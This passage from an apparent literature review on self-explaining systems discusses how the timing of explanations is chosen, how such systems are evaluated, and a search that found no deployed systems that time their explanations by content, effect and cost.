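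This model does calculate when to explain, but mainly by minimising effort, and it does not reward better decisions. That may be enough for a passenger who cannot intervene, but it would be risky for a supervisor, because the policy with the least workload could be one that never prompts the supervisor to check anything. *Timing Matters* (Bairy et al., 2025) reports that nobody had yet tested these workload-based strategies with users, and that the best moment for an explanation before an action remained unclear.

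### Tests and deployed systems

Better timing rules would be hard to compare because researchers have no standard way to evaluate self-explaining systems. Beyer and colleagues found that each team chooses the measures it considers sensible for its own case. Many teams prefer scores they can compute, such as how closely an explanation matches a baseline, because studies with people are slow and expensive. In user studies, participants typically do a task twice, once with explanations and once without, and researchers ask for their opinions or record how long they took. Practice can make the second attempt look better if everyone follows the same order.

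Of the 105 studies in the review, only three list the triggers for explanations as future work, while 22 list evaluation. All three are among the 24 self-explaining approaches, and one is MAB-EX. Beyer and colleagues call for methods that automatically determine when to explain, so that people do not get more explanations than they can handle.

A search found no deployed systems that use content, effect and cost to time their explanations. It drew on this review and a few academic and web searches on explanation timing and history-based explanation, but not on product documentation or news reports. The review could also have missed relevant work, because its search required terms such as "self-explainable" or "self-diagnosis", and none of its 24 self-explaining approaches is by Li and colleagues. A company may therefore be using such a calculation without having described it in a research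 paper.
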